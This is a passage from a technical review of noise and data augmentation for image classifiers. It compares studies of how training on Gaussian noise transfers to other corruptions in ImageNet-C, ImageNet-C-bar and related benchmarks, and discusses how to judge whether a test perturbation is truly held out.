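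The same difficulty exists for photographs. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a distance of 19 in pixel space. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes a standard colour picture by about 39. A classifier guaranteed to keep its prediction under every perturbation up to that size would therefore give the goldfinch and pineapple images the same label. Training on random noise does not require this, because a random draw almost never resembles a pineapple.

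### Harm to particular classes

Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found that random crops and colour changes affect ImageNet classes very differently. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends this result to augmentations that blend several images. The settings that give the best average accuracy can lower an individual class's accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.

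*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko et al., 2024) traced many of these losses to overlapping classes. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although some photographs show objects from several classes and some classes are almost indistinguishable. For example, a tight crop from a photograph of a sports car may contain only a wheel, and "car wheel" is a separate class. Training on such crops teaches the network to label wheels as sports cars. Part of the measured harm disappears when the evaluation accepts any correct label, because some of the counted errors were reasonable answers that the single official label excluded. Some real confusion remains, and adjusting the augmentation for the classes involved reduces it.

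*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the harm by the range of accuracies across classes, with and without augmentation. Suppose two equally common classes have accuracies of 90% and 70% without augmentation, and 96% and 68% with it. Augmentation raises the average from 80% to 82%, but it also widens the range from 20 to 28 points and makes the less accurate class worse.

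## From Gaussian noise to other corruptions

Gaussian noise is easy to generate, but few engineers expect their systems to encounter exactly that noise in use. They train on it hoping that the network will also work on images affected by blur, snow or compression. This generalization to other corruptions is step 4 of the argument. Two University of Tübingen studies that share an author tested it on photographs and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

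### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. The distortions they applied to the training images included blur, low contrast, quarter turns and two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random number between −w and w to every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Most distortions came in several strengths, and the program picked one at random for each image.

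For comparison, students saw each distorted image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 icons. Networks trained on a single distortion consistently beat the students on that distortion. On other distortions, the training improved performance slightly in a few cases and worsened it in others. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

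Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Another network trained on every distortion except uniform noise, and a second on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on the eight distortions they trained on, but only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on the omitted noise scored over 70%.

The images' low contrast may explain part of this failure. Geirhos and colleagues cut the contrast of their greyscale images to 30% before adding either kind of noise. Every original pixel therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so a pixel of exactly 0 or 1 must be salt-and-pepper noise. A network could learn to ignore those pixels and use the rest, which are undamaged. This would not help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues did not test whether the networks did this, and it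 would not explain why training on uniform noise failed to help with salt-and-pepper noise.

The study also found insensitivity in an ordinary ResNet-152 with no noise training, which labelled almost every image "bottle" when the noise was strong. Its prediction-change rate between two draws of strong noise would have been close to zero.

### Large gains from well-tuned noise

Rusak and colleagues took a standard ResNet-50 that already classified ImageNet well and continued training it at a low learning rate, adding noise to half the images in each batch. The best noise strength was about σ = 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where σ ranges from 0.08 to 0.38. Noise of this strength would move an image by about 194 in pixel space without clipping, and moves it by about 135 with clipping.

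| Test images | Accuracy before noise training | Accuracy after noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-C, all 15 corruption types | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-C, the 12 types other than noise | 42.3% | 47.1% |

Three of the 15 types are noise, so the last two rows determine the average accuracy on them before and after training:

$$\frac{15\times 39.2-12\times 42.3}{3}=26.8\%, \qquad \frac{15\times 49.4-12\times 47.1}{3}=58.6\%$$

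The paper's appendix lists results for the three noise types separately. Accuracy rose from 29% to 58% on Gaussian noise, from 27% to 59% on shot noise and from 24% to 57% on impulse noise. The average rose from 26.7% to 58.0%, which agrees with the calculation to within rounding. The three noise types make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for 6.4 of the 10.2 points of overall improvement.

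The improvement on the other 12 types averages 4.8 points, but it is very uneven:

| Corruption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 42% |
| Frost | 38% | 44% |
| Elastic distortion | 45% | 50% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% |
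| Contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |

Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on the exact five noise strengths that ImageNet-C uses. Its overall accuracy was almost the same, at 49.2%, but it averaged about 65% on the three noise types and only 45.2% on the rest. Matching the training noise to the test noise therefore raised accuracy on the noise types and lowered it on the other corruptions, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

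Noise was not the best training for the 12 other types either. A network trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, reached 50.4% on them. The alterations include rotations, shifts, shears and colour changes. Rusak and colleagues caution that some of these may overlap with the test corruptions because, for example, reducing the number of colour levels looks much like JPEG compression.

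A similar experiment used MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits that also includes affine transforms. Noise training raised the average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%. But accuracy went from 57% to 56% on shifted digits and from 92% to 93% on rotated digits, and it did not change on sheared and scaled digits. This is expected, because random noise barely penalises slopes in the network's output along the affine directions.

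### Noise designed to fool the network

If Gaussian noise helps, noise chosen to do the most damage might help more. Rusak and colleagues built a small generator network that turns random numbers into noise, and trained it to maximize the classifier's loss. The generator treats every pixel separately and in the same way, so it can change how often large and small values occur but can't produce a pattern across the image. A fixed limit on the total size of the noise keeps it from raising the loss just by making the noise stronger.

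Training then alternated between the classifier and the generator. Half of each batch stayed clean, 30% received noise from the current generator, and 20% received noise from its earlier versions so that the classifier would not lose what it had learned about them. Several times per pass through the data, a new generator replaced the old one and was trained to find new weaknesses in the classifier.

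To measure robustness to noise itself, Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each image until the classifier made a mistake. For the original ResNet-50, the median length of Gaussian noise that caused a mistake was 39 (σ ≈ 0.1), compared with only about 16 for learned noise.

| Training | Gaussian noise needed | Learned noise needed | Accuracy on the 12 other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.0 | 15.7 | 42.3% |
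| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 95.4 | 47.7% |

A classifier trained on learned noise withstood nearly twice as much Gaussian noise and three times as much learned noise as one trained on ordinary noise, but its accuracy on the other corruptions was only 0.6 points higher. Most of the transfer seems to come from moderate noise robustness, and further noise robustness adds little.

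A second generator could also make neighbouring pixels vary together, in patches of up to 3 by 3 pixels. Some of its noise resembled snow, and the network trained with it reached 39% accuracy on snow, compared with 36% for the pixel-by-pixel generator and 35% for Gaussian noise. Averaged over the 12 corruption types, this network did no better than the one trained on Gaussian noise.

Both kinds of noise training also helped a little against adversarial attacks. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.001, a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Under these attacks, accuracy was 18.1% for a standard network, 28.1% after Gaussian noise training and 28.6% after training on learned noise. A network trained specifically against attacks reached 58.5%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 60.5%.

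### Why the two studies disagree

The findings conflict most on transfer between types of noise. Training only on Gaussian noise raised one network's accuracy on impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%. But Geirhos and colleagues found almost no transfer between two kinds of noise that seem just as closely related. The studies differed in noise severity, starting weights, amount of training data and share of clean images.

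Rusak and colleagues emphasise the severity of the noise. Geirhos and colleagues' strongest uniform noise, with w = 0.9, has a standard deviation of 0.9/√3 = 0.52, close to the best value of σ in the later study. But it was added to images with 30% of their normal contrast, so relative to the picture it was as strong as σ = 0.52/0.3 = 1.7 at full contrast. It also pushed 44% of all pixels to the limits of the valid range. However, after the same contrast adjustment, only three of the eight training strengths exceed 0.5 and four are below 0.2, so the network also had plenty of mildly noisy examples. The later experiments show that σ matters when fine-tuning on Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues did not repeat the all-but-one experiment with weaker noise, so severity is a plausible but not established explanation of its result.

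The starting weights matter at least somewhat. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network from random weights on noise for 120 epochs, and report that it did worse than the fine-tuned one. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement the starting weights explain.

Architecture cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies used ResNet-50. It also explains little of why Ford and colleagues found weak gains from noise training with InceptionV3. When Rusak and colleagues trained that network with their own recipe at σ = 0.4, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 41.6% to 49.5%, much as ResNet-50's had. The two InceptionV3 results differ mostly on the noise types. On the other 12 types, the gains were about four and five points.

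Architecture affects how well a network withstands noise. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) compared 1,174 pretrained models on clean and noisy ImageNet images. For one vision transformer, raising the input resolution from 224 to 384 pixels improved clean accuracy from 81.8% to 84.2% but lowered accuracy under noise from 60.9% to 54.9%. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of pets, replacing an early max-pooling layer with average pooling raised accuracy under noise from 41.8% to 49.3%. Averaging k independent noise values divides their variance by k, whereas the largest of several noisy values tends to be too high. These experiments did not measure transfer to other corruptions.

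### The share of clean images

Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean but did not test other proportions. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) came close to doing so in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, where they alternated between epochs (complete passes through the training data) with and without noise. They trained a convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-100 and varied how often noisy epochs occurred. The table gives error rates for Gaussian noise. The values for noise corruptions are calculated from the two published averages in the same way as before.

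| Noisy epochs out of 100 | Clean images | Noise corruptions | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7% | 75% | 47.1% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 60% | 42.8% |
| 50 | 28.3% | 46% | 41.5% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 46% | 51.9% |

Training with noise in every other epoch reduced the network's errors on unfamiliar corruptions compared with training without noise, but training with noise in every epoch increased them. The two schedules worked equally well on noise corruptions, so the extra noisy epochs considerably increased errors on unfamiliar corruptions without reducing errors on noise.

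Most of that damage is a general loss of accuracy rather than stability. Moving from clean images to the other corruptions adds 21.4 points of error without noise training, 17.8 with 20 noisy epochs, 13.2 with 50 and 8.5 with 100. By this measure, the network trained entirely on noise was the most stable of the four, but it also misclassified 43% of clean images and so had less accuracy to lose. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network depending on whether they report error rates or changes in error.

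A shortage of clean images could explain weak results from recipes that add noise to every image. This explanation is less convincing for the all-but-one experiment, because Geirhos and colleagues seem to have included undistorted photographs in their training mix. They also trained their networks from scratch on only about a fifth of ImageNet. None of the experiments separates these factors from severity.

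### Noise in patches and matched pairs

A single training image can also contain both clean and noisy regions. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) add Gaussian noise only inside a randomly placed square. When the square covers the whole image, this is ordinary noise training. Very strong noise in a small square destroys everything inside it, so the method then resembles Cutout, an older method that blanks out a random square.

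Their motivation was a trade-off between those two methods. In their experiments, Cutout tended to improve accuracy on clean images without making networks more robust to noise, while ordinary noise did the reverse. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian avoided the choice. The table gives corruption errors relative to the network trained without any of these methods, so values below 1 are improvements:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Error, all corruptions | Error, without noise types |
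|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |

Ordinary noise barely reduced the error on unfamiliar corruptions here, whereas noise in patches reduced it by 14%. The advantage of patches was smaller on ImageNet, where the mCE of ResNet-50 fell from 75.3 to 73.9 with ordinary noise and to 71.4 with patches.

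Part of the advantage of noise in patches comes from a weak baseline. For each method, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the setting most robust to noise among those with a clean accuracy of at least 76.0% for ResNet-50, or the setting with the highest clean accuracy if none reached that minimum. For ordinary noise, this procedure selected σ between 0 and 0.1, with a clean accuracy of 75.6%. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, which let them use σ = 0.5 with a clean accuracy of 75.9% and reach an mCE of 64. Well-tuned ordinary noise therefore did better on ImageNet than noise in patches.

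The patches also help in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. On clean images from COCO, a standard collection for this task, the usual score out of 100 was 33.2 with standard training, 29.3 with ordinary noise and 34.2 with patches. When the test images had noise with σ = 0.25, both kinds of noise training raised the score from 11.6 to 26.1.

Another method trains on each image together with its noisy copies. In *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021) apply the ordinary loss only to the clean image. A second term compares the class probabilities p(x) for the clean image with those for the noisy copy:

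$$L(f(x),y)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\delta}\,D\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, λ sets the weight of the comparison, and the program draws a new σ between 0 and σ_max for each noisy copy. The varying strength is there to stop the network from memorising one noise level. For weak noise and two classes, the comparison term is approximately

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6}\;p(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|^2$$

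This is the slope penalty of ordinary noise training with cross-entropy, except that σ² is replaced by its average, σ_max²/3, and an engineer can strengthen the penalty by raising λ without making the noise stronger. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report improvements of 4.2 to 18.4% over other methods on unfamiliar kinds of noise. They had to combine the method with AugMix to do best on all corruptions. They name contrast and fog among the corruptions that training at one fixed noise level does not handle well.

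### Coarse structure and fine detail

Fog and contrast are the recurring exceptions, and Yin and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly and carry broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and other fine detail. In natural images, a wave's amplitude is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its frequency, so low frequencies dominate. Independent pixel noise has the same average power at every frequency, so it obscures fine detail long before it affects broad shapes.

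The best response to this can be calculated for a linear system. If a wave has average power S in clean images and the noise adds power σ², the estimate with the smallest squared error multiplies the noisy wave by

$$\frac{S}{S+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the noise power is 1 at every frequency and the signal power is 100 at frequency 1. If amplitudes are proportional to 1/frequency, the signal power is 1 at frequency 10 and 0.04 at frequency 50. The best multipliers are then 0.99, 0.50 and 0.04, so the system keeps nearly all of the slowest wave and discards nearly all of the fastest. Similarly, the noise-trained model with two inputs relied mainly on the input with the larger signal.

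A network that has learned to rely less on fine detail should cope better with noise and with blur, which removes fine detail. It should have no advantage, and may be at a disadvantage, when a corruption affects the broad structure it now depends on. Fog does this by adding a haze that varies slowly across the image. Reducing the contrast does it too, because it shrinks every frequency component by the same fraction, so the largest absolute changes are at low frequencies, where the components are largest.

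Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested the first part of this account. They added a single wave of fixed strength to each test image, varied its frequency and direction, and recorded the error rate. Noise-trained networks were less sensitive to high-frequency waves than standard ones, and their first-layer filters contained little fine structure. When the test images contained only high frequencies, the noise-trained network did much worse than a standard one, while networks trained with Cutout or Patch Gaussian did about as well as the standard one. This confirms that noise training can make a network discard usable detail. The experiment used stronger noise than the accuracy comparisons, with σ up to 1, to make the effect easier to see.

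The effect of noise training varies by corruption. Rusak and colleagues found the largest gains for frosted-glass blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur, and none for fog, contrast or brightness. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that ordinary noise training increased a 200-layer ResNet's corruption error from 49.7 to 52.5 for fog and from 65.8 to 69.9 for contrast.

Training against adversarial attacks produces an extreme version of the same pattern. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way. It was more accurate than a standard network on pixelated images (53.4% against 44.8%), but less accurate in fog (5.8% against 45.8%) and at low contrast (7.8% against 39.1%).

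Handwritten digits are a clear exception. On MNIST-C, Gaussian noise training raised accuracy on foggy images from 50% to 91%, the largest improvement for any corruption in the benchmark. Frequency alone would not lead us to expect this. Whether noise training helps with fog evidently depends on the images and the task as well as on the frequencies that fog changes.

### Vision transformers in 2026

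Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. They fine-tuned six copies of the model, three on Gaussian blur and three on Gaussian noise, each at a different severity. Despite the paper's title, none of the training perturbations were adversarial. Each copy trained on 10,000 corrupted ImageNet images for at most ten epochs, and the tests used 1,000 new images.

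Accuracy on blurred images was 64.9% for the original model and 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3% for the copies trained on increasingly strong blur. Accuracy on noisy images likewise rose with the strength of the noise used in training. Training on one corruption left accuracy almost unchanged on the other and on clean images.

This appears to contradict the eight-point gain on defocus blur that Rusak and colleagues obtained from noise, but the noise training here was much milder. The strongest training noise had σ = 0.26, about half the best value for ResNet-50, and each copy trained on at most 100,000 noisy examples. A gain of two points would also be hard to detect, because the standard error is 1.5 points with 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 65%. The result does show that a short course of noise training can help with noise without helping with blur.

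Gao and colleagues also examined the features of the model trained on the strongest blur. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that converts a list of features into a much longer list in which most entries are zero, and compared the longer lists for each image and its blurred copy. The lists were about as similar as in the original model, although accuracy on blurred images had risen by ten points. If this measure is adequate, the predictions became more robust without the features becoming much more invariant, which is the problem described in step 3.

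Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of transformer on the whole of ImageNet for 30 epochs, adding noise in about one epoch out of five. That gave the model at least fifty times as many noisy examples as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. They also rescaled each noisy update to 40% of the size of recent clean updates, because switching to noisy data otherwise caused sudden large changes in the weights. The table shows the error rates of the transformer, averaged over five runs:

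| Test images | Standard fine-tuning | With interleaved Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.1% | 19.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| Defocus blur | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Motion blur | 64.4% | 61.6% |
| Brightness | 55.8% | 52.5% |
| Contrast | 81.8% | 79.3% |
| Fog | 70.7% | 67.3% |
| All 12 types other than noise | 67.2% | 64.3% |

Errors fell on all 15 corruption types, and from 55.9% to 53.8% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, which no simple corruption could produce. Gaussian noise helped ResNet-50 less, lowering its average error on ImageNet-C from 89.1% to 88.2%, while impulse noise lowered it to 87.3%. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that noise works best when it counters a network's built-in tendencies. Impulse noise would discourage a convolutional network from relying on a few nearby pixels, and Gaussian noise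 would push a transformer towards local detail.

This last suggestion is the opposite of the frequency account, in which Gaussian noise makes a network rely less on fine detail. The transformer's results do not match that account well either. It improved by 2 to 3.5 points on every corruption other than noise, and most on fog and brightness. Such even gains look more like the result of a generally better classifier than a specific effect of noise training on blur.

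The absolute error rates are also much higher than those in Rusak and colleagues' tests. The standard ResNet-50 in this study misclassified 79% of the images with altered brightness and 89% of ImageNet-C as a whole. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, a standard ResNet-50 with similar clean accuracy misclassified 32% and 61%, respectively. A gap this large suggests a difference in the test images or in how the program prepared them, and the paper does not explain it. If the preparation acted as an extra corruption in every condition, a model that learned to cope with it would improve by nearly the same amount on all 15 corruption types.

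## When a test perturbation counts as held out

Step 4 of the argument says that stability extends to perturbations not used in training, so it depends on what "not used" means. A test perturbation can differ from the training perturbations to four degrees:

| Degree of separation | After training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 | After training on rotations of up to 15° |
|---|---|---|
| New random draw | Fresh noise with σ = 0.1 | A rotation by some other angle below 15° |
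| New severity | Noise with σ = 0.3 | A rotation by 40° |
| New family | Impulse noise | A shear |
| New and dissimilar family | Fog | A change of colour |

Training draws fresh random numbers at every step, so a test at the training settings already uses new draws. Such a test shows whether the training worked but does not measure transfer. A test at a new severity shows how far stability extends beyond the training range, as in the comparison of rotations inside and outside ±60°. For step 4, a perturbation is held out only if its family is new and dissimilar to everything in training.

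Names are a poor guide to dissimilarity. Shear and rotation are different transforms in any software library, yet every small shear contains a rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{stretch along a diagonal}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{rotation by about } 5.7°}$$

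A network trained on rotations of up to 15° has therefore already learned to cope with part of this shear.

### Shifted copies and motion blur

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the usual safeguard against overlap, removing from the training recipe any transform that also appears in the test, is not enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of basic transform, such as a shift or a change of colour. As in AugMix, they overlaid several randomly transformed copies of each image.

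None of the recipes included motion blur. The networks trained with geometric transforms still did much better on motion-blurred test images than one trained on clean images, while colour transforms did not help.

The reason is that motion blur is itself an average of shifted copies. A moving camera spreads each point of the scene along a line while the shutter is open. Take a row of pixels with one bright pixel in the middle, shift it by −1, 0 and +1 pixels, and average the three copies:

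$$0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0\;\;\tfrac13\;\;\tfrac13\;\;\tfrac13\;\;0$$

The result is exactly a horizontal motion blur three pixels long. Interpolation also blurs the image, since a single half-pixel shift averages each pixel with its neighbour, which is a motion blur two pixels long. Affine augmentation therefore includes slight blur even when none is intended.

### The minimal sample distance

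To measure how similar two transforms are, Mintun and colleagues describe each one by its effect on a network's features. They use the last hidden layer φ of a network trained with only standard augmentation. For a transform t, they average the change in the features over a fixed sample of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\varphi(t(x)) - \varphi(x)\big]$$

Two transforms are similar if they move the features by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. To compare a whole training recipe with a corruption, they draw a large set A of random transforms from the recipe and compute the minimal sample distance:

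$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c\, f(c) \big\|$$

Here c runs over random instances of the corruption. The formula averages the effect of the corruption and finds the sampled augmentation closest to that average. The main experiments used 100 images, 100 instances of each corruption and 100,000 augmentations.

Comparing the average augmentation with the average corruption gives misleading results for a mixed recipe. Suppose impulse noise moves the features by (10, 0) and motion blur moves them by (0, 10). A recipe that applies impulse noise to 5% of the images and motion blur to the rest has an average effect of (0.5, 9.5), at a distance of 13.4 from impulse noise. With equal shares, the distance falls to 7.1. The minimal sample distance is zero in both cases, because both recipes include impulse noise.

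Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of these two corruptions. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it, as expected from the minimal sample distance. They attribute this to networks' ability to learn from rare examples. A few similar images among many dissimilar ones are therefore enough to make a test perturbation familiar.

They found the same with AugMix, which normally produces about five million different transforms in a training run. A random selection of about 1,000 worked just as well. Training on only the 100 or so transforms closest to the test corruptions raised accuracy by about one percentage point over ordinary AugMix, whereas training on the most distant ones lowered it by about five points. Whether training includes transforms similar to the test corruptions matters much more than how often it uses them.

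### How well the distance predicts errors

For a broader test, Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of nine basic transforms, five geometric and four of colour. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. For each corruption, they calculated the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if sorting the combinations by distance gives the same order as sorting them by error.

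The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The other three were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

Mintun and colleagues suspect that the distance measure fails for brightness because brightness is a single property that varies a lot between images, so an average over images describes it badly. Features from a different type of network did no better on the same three corruptions, and the correlation for brightness fell to 0.08. A large measured distance is therefore useful evidence, but not proof, that a corruption is unfamiliar.

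The variety of a recipe might also explain the correlations. A recipe with more transforms tends to come closer to every corruption, and its variety might improve the network for reasons unrelated to that closeness. Variety can't fully explain the correlations, though, because individual transforms had specific effects. Adding horizontal shifts brought a recipe much closer to motion blur but hardly any closer to impulse noise. Solarising, which creates bright pixels as impulse noise does, showed the opposite pattern.

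The measure also helps explain some of the transfer from Gaussian noise to other corruptions. Frosted-glass blur is classed as a blur, but it works by swapping nearby pixels at random, and Mintun and colleagues found that it behaves more like noise. Among the 12 corruptions not classed as noise, Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network improved most on frosted-glass blur, by 11 points. Without it, the network's average gain on these corruptions falls from 4.8 to just over 4 points, so most of the transfer still needs another explanation.

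### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains much of the success of augmentation on ImageNet-C, the same networks should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a benchmark to test this, ImageNet-C̄, pronounced "ImageNet-C-bar", in four steps:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, each at ten severities that leave the image recognisable to people.
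2. They assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five severities. In every candidate, the average error of an ordinarily trained network was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For each corruption in a candidate, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption in feature space.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance.

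Matching the difficulty is essential because stronger distortions tend to lie further from everything else. A search for distance alone would probably pick the most destructive corruptions, and networks would do worse on them because of their severity. The final ten corruptions include sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, concentric sine waves and several kinds of noise that ImageNet-C lacks. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at results from any special training method.

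The table shows error rates for ResNet-50. AutoAugment combines geometric and colour transforms according to a learned policy, Stylized-ImageNet redraws the training photographs in the style of other pictures, and DeepAugment distorts images by altering the internal values of a network that reproduces them. "Learned noise" refers to Rusak and colleagues' version, which uses small patches.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement, ImageNet-C | Improvement, ImageNet-C-bar |
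|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix kept 60% of its improvement over the baseline, while Patch Gaussian kept 12%. These corruptions do not seem to be harder in general. Results for five other models, whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent trend.

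Most of the small remaining benefit of noise training comes from one corruption, "blue noise sample". Mintun and colleagues concede that this corruption resembles impulse noise and that its large measured distance may be a failure of their method. On the other nine corruptions, Patch Gaussian lowered the average error by only 0.3 points and learned noise by 0.6, while AugMix lowered it by 3.0. Both kinds of noise training slightly increased the error on brown noise, which has most of its power at low frequencies. This fits the frequency account, in which noise training makes a network depend on coarse structure.

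### Poor transfer or useful breadth

Mintun and colleagues read these results pessimistically, concluding that transfer to dissimilar corruptions is inconsistent and typically quite poor, though the results also support a more hopeful reading. One of the ten corruptions, "inverse sparkles", caused errors of 74 to 77% whatever the training method. A slightly different choice of corruptions could also have changed the conclusion. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost level with the baseline.

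Still, every method in the table beat the baseline, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix beat it by 9.4 points. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this is because a recipe with many different transforms is more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption. If they are right, broad augmentation works by covering more of the possible corruptions rather than by teaching a general invariance. That coverage is still valuable to an engineer, who cannot know which corruptions a system will meet. For training on noise alone, the pessimistic reading fits the evidence better.

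More recent experiments show a similar pattern for noise. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, added noise in patches to a recipe that also blanks out random parts of the training images. They left out every noise type that appears in the test sets. The table shows what the noise added to accuracy, in percentage points:

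| Dataset | Original corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +12.2 | +3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | +13.6 | +3.6 |
| TinyImageNet | +1.2 | +1.2 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, training with noise helped about four times as much on the original benchmark, even though training included none of that benchmark's noise types. Excluding the benchmark's transforms by name did not remove the advantage of training on similar ones.

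Blanking out parts of the images had the opposite effect, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.3 points on the original corruptions and by 7.9 points on the dissimilar ones. This is probably because lines, sparkles and checkerboards also cover parts of an image. Mintun and colleagues chose their corruptions to differ from ImageNet-C, but those corruptions may still resemble the ones a network was trained on, so whether a perturbation is held out depends on that network's training.

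Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to training examples and corruptions to test examples, which makes ImageNet-C a test set with only 15 examples. They conclude that researchers who tune their augmentation on it need a separate set of dissimilar transforms for the final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are too similar to the 15 test types to solve this problem.

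### What is held out for a model trained on web images

Calling a test perturbation held out assumes that researchers know what the network trained on. This is a fair assumption for ImageNet, a fixed collection of mostly clean photographs, but not for billions of images from the web. Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, contains the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

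Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms and easily found similar pictures. The scores of models trained on web-scale data levelled off at a high value on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, but varied widely on Li and colleagues' own benchmark, LAION-C. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the means and covariances of two sets of features differ, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

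The search results are the most direct evidence. High scores alone could also mean that the models handle unfamiliar corruptions well. The Fréchet distance compares whole collections, so it can miss rare matches, just as comparing the average augmentation with the average corruption can. If one web picture in a million resembled a LAION-C distortion, a collection of two billion would contain 2,000 such pictures, but they would barely affect the distance. Nobody has shown how much such rare examples help a model of this size.

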